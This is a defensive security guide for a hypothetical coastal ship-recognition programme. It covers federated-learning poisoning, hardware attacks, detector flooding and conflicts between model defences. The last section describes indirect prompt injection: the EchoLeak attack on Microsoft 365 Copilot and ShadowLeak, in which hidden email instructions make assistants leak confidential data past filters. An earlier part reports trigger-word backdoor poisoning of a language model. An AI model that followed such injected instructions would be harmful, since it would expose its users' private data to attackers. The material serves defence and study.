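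Some organisations need network inspection anyway, for fraud monitoring or because regulations require it. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) describes designs that NIST has demonstrated for both passive decryption and break-and-inspect. These designs apply to servers in data centres that the organisation controls, which would include the coastal ground server but not an assistant on a rented service.

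Defenders can also study packet sizes and timing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work that identified, with an F1 score of 0.866, which AI agent had produced a stretch of encrypted traffic. The paper also notes that the defender has to train a separate classifier for each agent and provider, and that the results are only probable and do not identify the user or program responsible. Padding would weaken this monitoring as well as the eavesdropper's attack, so a programme that adopts padding should check whether its own security team relies on it.

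### Secure aggregation and poisoned updates

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model without sharing their data. Suppose several countries' coastguards want a joint model to recognise ships but will not exchange photographs. Each trains a copy of the model on its own photographs and sends a central server an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and returns the improved model.

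An update can reveal something about the pictures used to compute it, so many systems add secure aggregation, which combines the participants' updates and reveals only their sum to the server. In a common design, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The masks hide each update and cancel when the server adds the updates.

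Suppose three coastguards, A, B and C, are updating a single model parameter. A and B are honest and want to change it by 0.2 and 0.3. C is an attacker and submits −5. A and B share a mask of 7, A and C share a mask of 4, and B and C share a mask of 9.

| Coastguard | True update | Masked update that the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 − 7 + 9 = 2.3 |
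| C | −5.0 | −5.0 − 4 − 9 = −18.0 |
| Sum | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Without masks, the server would see that −5 is out of line and could discard it. Masking makes each of the three values meaningless on its own, and A's honest update looks odder than B's only because of the random numbers. The server computes an average of −1.5 and moves the parameter the wrong way. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot prevent malformed or hostile updates.

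The server cannot rely on participants to check their own updates, because a malicious one will not. Several schemes instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a number satisfies a condition without revealing the number. *RoFL* (2021) uses them to enforce a norm bound, a limit on the overall size of an update. Each participant locks in its update with a cryptographic commitment and proves that the committed values stay within the limit. If the limit in the example were 0.5, C could submit no less than −0.5, and the average would be 0 instead of −1.5, so the attacker could still cancel the honest coastguards' updates but not reverse them.

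*RoFL*'s experiments found that norm bounds considerably reduce the range of attacks that work, but have limited effect on those that exploit a model's ability to memorise unusual examples. Teaching the coastguards' model to call any fast boat with an orange square a trawler, for example, may take only a modest update, because few ordinary pictures contain orange squares and the honest updates do nothing to correct the mistake. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also warns that a bound must be neither too tight nor too loose, and explores attacks in which one attacker poses as many participants. Ten false coastguards could each send −0.5 and pass every size check, so the programme has to verify participants' identities as well as their updates.

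*RFLPA* (2024) checks the direction of each update as well as its size. Each participant splits its update into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing individually, and distributes them to the others. Together, the participants calculate each update's size and its cosine similarity to a reference update from the server. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The server uses these values to give each participant a trust score, which is lower for suspicious updates. The participants then weight the shares by these scores and combine them, so the server receives the combined update but not the individual ones.

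In that design, every participant sends shares to every other participant. Five coastguards would exchange 5 × 4 = 20 sets of shares in the first round, which is manageable, but a thousand phones would exchange 999,000. The method also depends on the server's reference update. If the server calculates it from pictures of one harbour, a coastguard with very different boats may get a low trust score, and the joint model would then lose the rare examples that are most useful to it.

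*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) generalises the idea. Participants prove that their hidden update passed an agreed test for a particular attack. The paper notes that the proof is not itself a defence, since it only establishes that somebody ran the test. If the test would miss an orange square, a valid proof that the update passed gives very little protection.

A more recent proposal, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), addresses a different concern, whether the organisation running the server filtered the updates as promised. The server publishes proofs that it calculated the similarities correctly, excluded updates below the threshold and averaged the rest. In tests with several poisoning attacks, the filtering kept the loss of accuracy low and stable. The proofs also hide how many participants the server rejected, which protects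 participants' privacy but means an outside auditor could not tell from the proofs if the filter had excluded half of them.

Proofs take up participants' computing time, so designers keep the statements to be proved simple. Five coastguards with proper servers can handle this load more easily than a fleet of drones. They may also be able to reduce the load by trusting one coastguard among them to see individual updates. That coastguard can then inspect the updates directly, and secure aggregation becomes unnecessary.

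### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The owner of a program in a trusted execution environment relies on the processor and on the people with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000.

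According to The Hacker News (2025), the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) says this allows a dictionary to translate ciphertext back into plain data when the data has few possible values. The researchers used this technique to extract attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its statement about what software is running.

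A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine. An attacker could use it to produce a valid statement for an unprotected machine, and the programme's software would then release the ship model's decryption key to that machine. The programme's records would show a successful check, but the attacker could read the model and pictures. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying they could also compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing this way, because its chain of trust begins with the main processor.

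| Attack | Memory type | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel places both on its third-generation Xeon processors |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Reaches newer Intel and AMD processors, and GPU attestation |

Intel replied that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Because TEE.fail does not work over a network, this position is defensible for a company that rents servers in a guarded building and mainly fears remote intruders. It is less satisfactory for a programme that bought the technology to protect against people inside the building.

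The remaining fix is to control physical access and which machines receive keys. The programme can choose a host that locks its racks and records who opens them, and it can release keys only to machines it has registered, so that a valid signature from an unknown machine is not enough. These measures limit the choice of supplier and make it slower to add capacity in an emergency. They also make the programme rely on the host's staff for some of the protection that the trusted hardware was supposed to provide without them. An attacker who captures a drone always has physical access to its small computer, but that computer will probably use a different kind of chip, so these experiments do not measure its resistance.

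The host's malware scanner cannot read protected memory, so an intruder who gets into the retraining job through a software flaw is hidden from the host. The programme needs its own monitoring inside the protected environment, and should not list the host's scanner as a layer of defence for that job.

### Delay, compression and missing data

Security equipment can also change the model's inputs. Some gateways open every picture and save it again in a clean format, which removes malicious code hidden in the file. If the gateway uses lossy compression such as JPEG, it also discards fine detail. A ship-recognition model trained on these pictures will then receive different inputs when it runs on uncompressed images from cameras on shore and on vessels. The lost detail can matter for a distant boat, which may be only a few dozen pixels long.

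The same gateway invalidates the drones' signatures. Saving a picture again changes its hash, so the retraining job will reject the whole month's pictures as tampered with. Busy staff will probably respond by turning off the signature check, which removes the defence against an intruder who edits the image store. It is better to check the signature before cleaning the picture, keep the original in a locked archive, and have the gateway sign the cleaned copy. The programme then has to pay for extra storage and protect another signing key.

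Lost packets have a larger effect than their rate suggests. Suppose that one picture takes 100 packets and that an overloaded firewall drops 1% of them at random. If the link does not resend lost packets, the share of pictures that arrive whole is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

When video packets are lost, software often fills the gaps with grey blocks or repeats part of the previous frame. An input detector may flag those patches as manipulation. If this causes many false alarms, operators may raise the detector's threshold, which lets more real attacks through. Resending lost packets avoids the gaps but adds delay.

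Delays from network inspection can prevent a second sensor from confirming what the first one detected. If a camera's label spends five seconds in an inspection queue, a boat travelling at 40 knots will have moved about 100 metres by the time the label arrives. Software that only matches camera and radar reports within 50 metres of each other will then treat the boat as two vessels. Recording the time at the camera and matching on that time solves this with little extra work, provided that the clocks agree.

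Delay may have its most serious effect on the screens that protect a model. A screen that stops working can "fail open", letting inputs through, or "fail closed", blocking them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes fail-open behaviour in its Azure OpenAI service, whose optional filters include one for instructions hidden in documents. If the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply still carries the usual success code, and only an error message in the filtering results shows that filtering failed. An application that checks only the success code will treat unscreened text as screened.

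An ordinary control can trigger this failure. For example, a separate screen might have one second to respond and normally take 0.7 seconds. If a new inspection proxy on the way to the screen adds 0.4 seconds, the total rises to 1.1 seconds and every request goes through unscreened. The failure can go unnoticed because the proxy is working, the assistant still answers within the time allowed, and no one complains.

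Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. The programme then has to decide what to do with the affected requests. If 0.5% of 2,000 daily reports time out, failing open passes 10 unscreened reports a day to the assistant, while failing closed leaves 10 for an analyst to read in the original, which is easily manageable. But if the system fails closed, an attacker who overloads the screen can stop the assistant, so the analysts need to practise working without it. Failing closed is still the better risk for the coastal system, because the analysts would know that the assistant had stopped.

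### Questions for the tester

- Can someone who records only the sizes and times of encrypted messages tell what the assistant is summarising, or whether a drone has recognised a boat?
- Is padding or batching active on every route to the assistant, including the programming interface?
- At which points can software read an input in plain text, and is the input screen at one of them?
- Does the inspection proxy reject expired, forged and wrongly named certificates?
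- Which connections bypass inspection, and who approved each exemption?
- If a proxy vouches for the drones, what could an intruder do from that proxy?
- In joint training, what can the server check about a single participant's update, and what happens if several participants coordinate updates that each stay just inside the limit?
- Who can physically open the machines that hold the model, and will the key server refuse a valid attestation from an unregistered one?
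- Does a picture still pass its signature check after crossing all the security equipment, and does the model give it the same label as before?
- How do the ship model and its input detector behave at the packet loss and delay of the busiest hour?
- What happens to an input when a tester stops the screen, slows it down or makes it return an error?
- Can the operators find out, on the same day, how many inputs went through unscreened?

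## Checking where model defences and privacy rules undo one another

A model's own defences can also interfere with one another. Two defences conflict when they work less well together than separately. For example, differentially private training might erase a secret marker that the coastal programme plants in the ship model to recognise stolen copies. An unintended interaction occurs when a defence against one attack makes another attack easier. Training the ship model to resist painted decks, for instance, might help an adversary work out which photographs were in its training data.

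Testers find conflicts by measuring each defence alone and then both together. To find an unintended interaction, they have to run an attack that the defence was not designed to stop, and such attacks are easy to leave out of a test plan.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of published results, suggest that overfitting and memorisation cause most unintended interactions. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it gets that record right only because it trained on it:

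memorisation = P(correct if trained with the record) − P(correct if trained without it).

If ship classifiers trained with a photograph of a rare boat label it correctly 95% of the time, and classifiers trained without it do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.65.

The survey lists factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of rare classes and the size of the model. To predict a side effect, the user looks up the factors that a defence and an attack have in common. If increasing a factor makes both the defence and the attack more effective, or both less effective, the defence probably makes the attack easier. If it makes one more effective and the other less effective, the defence probably makes the attack harder. When the factors disagree, the user decides which one matters most.

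That decision can change the predicted effect. In the survey's table, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Based on four of them, the defence should make the attack harder, but based on the other two, it should make the attack easier. Experiments have found that it makes the attack easier. The survey reaches the same answer by giving most weight to how differently the model behaves on training records and on other records. Someone who did not already know the result could easily have chosen another factor.

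The method agrees with most published results, but Duddu and colleagues built the table from the same literature. They also tested two new predictions on census records. They first predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. With 10 attributes per person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes it hardly changed, as they had expected. They also predicted that explanations of a model's answers would reveal the make-up of its training data. With 15 attributes and one type of explanation, an attacker could tell 81% of the time whether a dataset was half female or 10% female. With 35 attributes, the attacker did no better than guessing.

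Both predictions were right, but random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The table also has too few factors to predict most interactions that involve poisoning or model theft, which are among the coastal programme's main concerns. The table is more useful as a list of side effects to test for.

| Defence | What it may make easier | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, model theft | The reason for the effect on theft is unclear |
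| Removing outliers from training data | Membership inference against the remaining records | The outliers were the most exposed records before |
| Differential privacy | Evasion | One study found the opposite with suitable settings |
| Explaining each answer | Evasion, membership inference, model theft | Explanations help people find bias |

Newer work on model inversion offers another explanation for some of these effects. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like, such as a person's face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that the general-purpose privacy defences that leaked least were also the least robust to the evasion attacks in AutoAttack. It attributes the lower leakage to the models' reliance on fragile features, which evasion attacks exploit. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness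 Tradeoff* (2026) found the same pattern in more recent defences once the attacker adapted to them. If fragile features are the cause, reducing memorisation will not remove the trade-off between privacy and robustness, so a programme that strengthens one should measure the other again.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) reported the best-known unintended interaction in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They tested six defences against evasion on three sets of small images (faces, clothing and CIFAR-10). Their attacker guessed that a picture was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. In a stronger version, the attacker first altered the picture to try to fool the model, then measured the model's confidence.

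Half of the test pictures came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers defined the attacker's advantage as

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).

On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.7% of the time against an adversarially trained one. Its advantage therefore rose from about 15% to 51%, a factor of 3.5. The advantage doubled on clothing images and rose by a factor of up to 4.5 on faces.

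The cause was a large gap in robustness between training pictures and new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked new ones, so resistance to an attack was a sign that a picture came from the training data.

A direct repeat of this comparison on current models seems to be missing, but recent work suggests that the absolute danger is smaller than these figures imply. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined LiRA, a leading attack. The attack was less effective, and its positive answers less reliable, when developers had limited overfitting and the attacker had to set the threshold without the target's data. The paper also assumed that at most 10% of the records an attacker checks are in the training data. Song and colleagues used an even split and the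 best possible threshold. If their 75.7% applied equally to both kinds of picture and only 10% came from the training data, the share of positive answers that were right would be

(0.1 × 0.757) ÷ (0.1 × 0.757 + 0.9 × 0.243) ≈ 26%.

For the ordinary model it would be 13%, so adversarial training still doubles the attacker's success. Waheed and colleagues, who built the Amulet library for measuring such interactions, found that a well-trained model of celebrity faces was not susceptible to LiRA. They had to overfit a model on purpose to make the attack work, and even then the best version of the attack was right only 61% of the time. As a quick first check, the coastal programme can compare the ship model's accuracy on attacked training pictures with its accuracy on attacked new ones. A wide gap would justify a full membership inference test.

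### Watermarks that other defences erase

A model watermark helps an owner prove that someone has stolen a model. The developer adds some unusual pictures with chosen labels to the training data, and a copy of the model should give those pictures the same labels. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, explain why this clashes with differential privacy. A watermark works only if the model memorises about a hundred of these pictures, but differentially private training limits the influence of each picture.

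They trained more than 1,000 small models on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, repeating each pairing ten times. They counted a pair as conflicting if ordinary or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, or if watermark recognition fell by more than 30. With differential privacy at ε = 3, watermark recognition fell sharply on all three datasets. Ordinary accuracy stayed close to what it was with differential privacy alone, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the loss.

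How many watermark matches an owner can lose depends on how many an unrelated model would produce by chance. With ten classes, an unrelated model guessing at random would match about 10 of 100 watermark labels. It would have about a 7% chance of matching 15 or more, but only about a 1 in 40 million chance of matching 30 or more. A badly damaged watermark may therefore still be good evidence, provided that unrelated models do guess at random.

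Szyller and Asokan tested two other ways to prove theft. One slightly alters the training pictures so that they leave a trace in any model trained on them. The other, a fingerprint called dataset inference, changes nothing and checks whether a suspect model behaves as if it had been trained on the owner's data.

| Proof of ownership | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
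| Odd pictures with chosen labels | Conflict | Conflict |
| Slight changes to training pictures | Works | Conflict |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works here, but Waheed and colleagues cite a study in which it failed |

Loosening the settings did not produce a good balance for any conflicting pair. Redesigning the ownership check to depend less on the other defence resolved its conflict with differential privacy, but not with adversarial training.

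### Predicting which defences will work together

Training a model with every combination of defences takes a lot of computation, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a short set of questions called Def\Con. The questions are about two defences, taken in the order the developer applies them.

1. Do both work at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
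2. Does the later defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, expect a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If not, expect them to work together.
3. Does the earlier defence exploit a weakness, as a watermark exploits a model's ability to learn a backdoor? If not, expect them to work together.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, expect a conflict.

If the coastal programme watermarks the ship model and then fine-tunes it on clean pictures to remove any backdoor an intruder has planted, Def\Con predicts that the two defences will conflict. In the experiment on clothing pictures, this kind of fine-tuning cut watermark recognition from 99.9% to 10.2%, because the watermark was itself a backdoor, which this fine-tuning is designed to remove.

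Def\Con was right about seven of eight pairs with published results, but Duddu and colleagues had refined it using that literature. The better test is on 30 new pairs, where it was right about 27. However, 22 of those pairs worked well together, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 22 times. Def\Con caught five of the eight conflicts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on working and conflicting pairs, was

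(22/22 + 5/8) ÷ 2 ≈ 81%.

This rose to 86% when different settings resolved one of the missed conflicts. All three errors were the dangerous kind, in which Def\Con approved a pair that failed. The most worrying case was adversarial training followed by pruning, which deletes parts of a model to remove backdoors.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, adversarial training | 86.9% | 76.6% |
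| Clothing, then pruning | 90.4% | 46.0% |
| Faces, adversarial training | 73.4% | 37.4% |
| Faces, then pruning | 80.3% | 0.0% |

Pruning removed much or all of the robustness while ordinary accuracy rose, so a team that checked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. Engineers also prune models to fit them onto small computers. That kind of pruning removes different parts and may do less harm, but the coastal programme should test attacks on both the drone and server versions.

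The researchers left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, and Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten. One pair is adversarial training with differential privacy, which a team worried about both evasion and leaks would naturally want. Other researchers have combined these two defences by rewriting the training objective, but that means building a new defence instead of using two existing ones.

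### What Amulet measured

Amulet cannot yet test two training-time defences together either, but it can measure how one defence affects an unrelated attack. In their most informative experiment, Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. They planted a trigger word in some of the 67,349 training sentences and measured how often the word made the model give the attacker's chosen answer. They then repeated the attack with differential privacy as the defence, although it is not designed to stop poisoning.

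| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, no defence | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but thousands of similar records can still push the model in the same direction. A team that tested it against only 67 poisoned sentences would conclude that it solves the problem, yet it would appear useless in a test with 3,367. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the protection measured at 67 sentences. It guarantees only that an attacker must alter at least ln(10) ÷ ε records to make an attack ten times more effective, which rounds up to three records when ε is 1.

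Amulet's other results are less clear. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attempts to infer people's race or sex from a model's outputs. Waheed and colleagues suggest that it may make models easier to copy, because on three of four datasets, copies agreed more closely with the original as training became stricter. But in a separate experiment of theirs, copies of an undefended CIFAR-10 model agreed with it on 86.5% of pictures, compared with 79–87% for copies of adversarially trained ones, which weakens that case.

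### How far the results carry over

| Work | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Faces, clothing, CIFAR-10 | Small and medium image networks |
| Szyller and Asokan | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 | Networks of 4 and 20 layers |
| Duddu and colleagues (survey) | Census records | Up to about 730,000 parameters |
| Duddu and colleagues (Def\Con) | Clothing, faces | Networks of 3 and 16 layers |
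| Waheed and colleagues | Census records, clothing, faces, CIFAR-10, sentences | Image networks, one 3-billion-parameter language model |

The images in the conflict studies are at most 48 pixels wide, so the experiments are not a close match even for the ship model. They are a worse match for the coastal assistant, because the only language model in the table chose between two answers and did not write text. According to the survey, text and image generators can also repeat training data word for word while overfitting very little, so a small gap between training and test accuracy is weak evidence that a large language model will not do this. The mechanisms probably carry over, since a watermark needs memorisation in a model of any size, but the percentages do not. A programme should therefore measure its own pairs before relying on them.

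### Keeping or deleting logs

Data protection rules can also weaken security. To investigate a suspected attack, the coastal programme needs logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the version running and the account involved. But those logs contain faces on deck, the positions of private boats and the questions analysts asked.

Deleting logs protects these people but can destroy evidence. Suppose the programme keeps logs for 30 days, and an intruder alters labels from 1 to 21 March. If an analyst notices the faulty model on 20 May, the last relevant log will have been deleted a month earlier. Slow drift is also hard to detect without older data to compare this month's pictures with.

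Masking has similar problems. Replacing every ship's name with a blank also removes any instruction that an attacker hid in the name. Blurring faces changes the picture, so the input detector may give a different score when an investigator reruns it on the blurred copy.

Keeping everything in the logs creates a new target for thieves. At 2,000 reports a day, a year of logs holds 730,000 reports, compared with 60,000 for 30 days. A thief who steals the original pictures from the logs does not need membership inference, so the programme will have given up accuracy for differential privacy and gained little privacy in return.

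As a workable compromise, the programme might keep full pictures and text for 30 days and a short record of each event for two years. The short record could hold the time, model version, label, detector score and a pseudonym for the account. That is enough to notice that the share of fishing vessels has doubled since last summer, or that one account changed 400 labels in a week.

If the programme creates pseudonyms by hashing account names, anyone with a staff list can hash every name on it and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored away from the logs.

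Encrypting each day's full logs with a separate key also helps with deletion, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A team that doesn't administer the logs should hold the keys, and opening a day's logs should take two people and leave a record.

Sealed samples preserve some evidence for longer. The programme encrypts a random selection of full inputs, keeps it for perhaps a year and opens it only for an investigation. If it keeps a fraction *q* of inputs and an attack involves *k* of them, the chance of having at least one is

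1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

A 2% sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one picture from an attack that alters 300, but only about a 10% chance of including a painted boat that appears in five. The programme should therefore also seal every input that the detector flagged or an analyst disputed, though an attack that nobody noticed may still leave no trace.

### Deletion requests

People in the European Union can, in some circumstances, require an organisation to erase their personal data. A military programme's civilian partners may have to comply even if the programme itself is exempt. Suppose a fisherman asks a partner agency to delete 40 photographs of his boat. Deleting them from the image store does not remove their influence on the current model, so the agency has to retrain it, and testers have not examined the retrained model.

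Deleting pictures will probably make almost no difference for a common type of boat, but if a rare type has only 50 training pictures, losing 40 could leave the model unable to recognise it. Deleting test pictures can also make the scores less reliable. If only ten test pictures of a class remain, one mistake changes its score by 10 percentage points.

Deletion can also expose other people. The survey by Duddu and colleagues cites a study in which researchers removed the most memorised records and retrained the model, which then memorised other records that had previously been safer. An attacker could use deletion requests to damage the model. For example, a smuggling group that owns several boats of one type could weaken the model, without breaking into any system, by asking for all pictures of its boats to be deleted.

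The programme can collect deletion requests and apply them at the next monthly retraining, if the legal deadline allows. It should then retest the affected classes and compare the new model with the old one before release. It must also delete the pictures from backups, or restoring a clean dataset after a poisoning attack will bring the fisherman's pictures back. An older model kept as a fallback was still trained on them, so the programme has to decide how long it can justify keeping that model.

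If the signed ledger of training data keeps an ordinary hash of each deleted picture, anyone who has both the ledger and a copy of the picture can confirm that it was once in the training set, which is membership inference without uncertainty. The programme can instead record a random number for each picture and store the link between number and picture separately, so that it can destroy the link on request.

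### What a refusal tells an attacker

When an input detector visibly refuses a picture, the sender learns which side of the threshold it fell on. Suppose an attacker with a partner agency's account has a plain picture that the detector passes and a patterned one that it refuses. They submit a blend halfway between the two, see whether it passes, and keep halving the remaining gap. After ten submissions, they know where the threshold lies between the two pictures to within 1/1,024 of the original gap. They can then try other patterns and keep the one that changes the ship's label most without setting off the detector. If the refusal includes a score, the search is faster.

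The system can reveal less by giving every sender the same acknowledgement and sending suspicious pictures to a quarantine queue. It can also return results in batches, so that each step of an attacker's search takes hours. These measures delay results for honest users, who may not learn that a scratched lens is causing their pictures to fail. A named contact who can explain refusals to verified users would help, though an attacker may try to deceive that person too.

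Some responses cannot be hidden. If an alarm sends out a patrol boat, a smuggler who sees the boat coming learns that the pattern failed, and one who lands the cargo undisturbed learns that it may have worked. Sending some patrols at random makes both conclusions less reliable.

### Flooding the detector

An attacker can also use the detector to stop legitimate work without fooling the ship model. Suppose the detector normally holds 100 legitimate inputs a day for review, and one analyst can check 480. If an attacker sends 2,000 inputs a day designed to look suspicious, the queue receives 2,100. The analyst can check only 23% of them, so most of the legitimate inputs wait, and the backlog grows by 1,620 a day.

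Staff under this pressure will probably raise the threshold. Automatic blocking can be just as harmful. If the system blocks any vessel whose name appears in several suspicious messages, an attacker can broadcast such messages with a legitimate ship's name in them until the assistant rejects every report about that ship. If a detector retrains on the inputs it has flagged, an attacker can do similar harm more slowly, for example by sending many manipulated pictures of red-hulled boats, which may train the detector to treat red hulls as suspicious.

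The damage is limited if each source has its own queue and a daily share of the analyst's time. If ten partner agencies each get 48 reviews a day, a flood from one stolen account delays only that agency's work. Open radio channels are harder to protect because anyone can transmit under any name, so they should share a single allowance. A person should approve any lasting block, and the detector should learn only from cases an analyst has confirmed.

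A flood can also erase evidence. If the log store holds 100 gigabytes and normally receives 2 gigabytes a day, it keeps 50 days of logs. An attacker who raises the volume to 20 gigabytes a day cuts that to five days and can push out the record of an earlier break-in. The programme can prevent this by reserving storage for each source and raising an alarm when the oldest log is younger than the retention rule requires.

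## Securing language-model assistants and agents

Network security works largely by checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Ordinary software stores or displays the text, but a language model may follow it as an instruction. Suppose an officer at a partner agency copies a ship's radio message into a report and emails it to the coastal programme. The officer's account is genuine, the encryption works and nobody has tampered with the email. But the ship's crew wrote one of the sentences in the report, and the programme's assistant may act on it.

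In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, without ever communicating with the model directly. As Microsoft (2025) explains, the application joins the user's request and the outside text into a single input, and the model can mistake part of that text for a request. The instructions may be invisible to people, such as white letters on a white page, but a plain text file also works. The harm depends on what the model can access. If it can open mail or use tools, it may leak data or act with the user's credentials.

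### EchoLeak, layer by layer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails, files and chats that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak that material without the user clicking on anything. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material without reproducing it, so its account of Microsoft's filters is partly inference. The attacker's email sits in the inbox until the user asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the email's hidden instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image. When the user's software tries to load the image, its request sends those details to the attacker.

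| Control | Its job | Why it did not stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Email security (assumed) | Block malicious messages | The email was plain text with no malware |
| Injection classifier | Spot instructions aimed at the model | The text read like a request to a person |
| Copilot's permissions | Limit what Copilot can read | Copilot could read whatever the user could, and combined outside email with internal files |
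| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It missed an alternative way of writing a link |
| Content security policy | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |
| The user | Notice something odd | The leak needed no click, and the answer did not mention the email |

Most of the automatic controls checked for familiar patterns, such as a typical injection, a standard link or an approved site name, and none checked whether text from confidential files was about to leave the organisation. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's team took about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot. With that much preparation, an attacker can find a way past each layer.

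Aim told Microsoft about the flaw soon after finding it. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May, and took five months to complete the repair. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said in its June advisory that the issue was fully addressed and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips that style of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside text, and that customers reportedly gained options to keep outside messages out of some answers. The stripping closes a known route, and the options could also block routes that nobody has found yet, but Copilot will then ignore some relevant email.

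GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation. It gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Much of the gap arises because Microsoft's score treats the attack as crossing from one security boundary into another, while the database's score does not. The boundary is hard to locate when a model reads strangers' mail and private files together.

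A year later, researchers found a similar way to extract data. Microsoft's notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) describes another critical leak, which the company had already fixed. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the victim had to click a link this time, and that the attack bypassed the content security policy through Bing, another Microsoft service. Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported problem, but this second leak suggests that they are hard to find.

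### Limiting what a misled model can do

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Copilot's injection classifier is probabilistic, while removing a tool is deterministic because an assistant with no email tool cannot send an email. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems to contain it.

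Least privilege applies to data as well as tools. Reddy and Gujral recommend sorting sources by how far the organisation trusts them and having the assistant answer from one group at a time, using internal sources by default. They argue that this would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would not have used a stranger's email to answer a question about an internal project. However, their summary table lists this measure as failing against the automatic leak, so an organisation should test it before relying on it.

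An agent also needs its own identity. If the coastal assistant runs under an analyst's account, it can open everything the analyst can, and its actions will be logged as the analyst's. With a separate account, the programme can give the assistant less access, trace what it did and disable it without locking the analyst out.

The safest rule for outgoing connections is to allow a short list of destinations and block everything else. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks got round such a list by using a permitted service as a relay, so testers should check whether each permitted destination will fetch other addresses. The list must also be enforced where requests start. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The request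 came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the organisation's monitoring of its own computers might have recorded nothing. An organisation that rents its assistant therefore needs the provider to enforce the list.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. An analyst could give five approvals a day proper attention, but 200 would take more than three hours at a minute each, and a busy analyst would soon approve them unread.

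Approval also gives little protection if the agent can change the action afterwards. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request. When the agent proposes an action, a gateway outside the model adds the caller's identity and records every detail that matters, including the recipient. A policy engine approves or refuses that request, and can require the user to confirm it. Only a separate program can carry out the action. It first checks that the approval is recent, has not already been used for another action and matches the request, so the check fails if the agent has changed the recipient.

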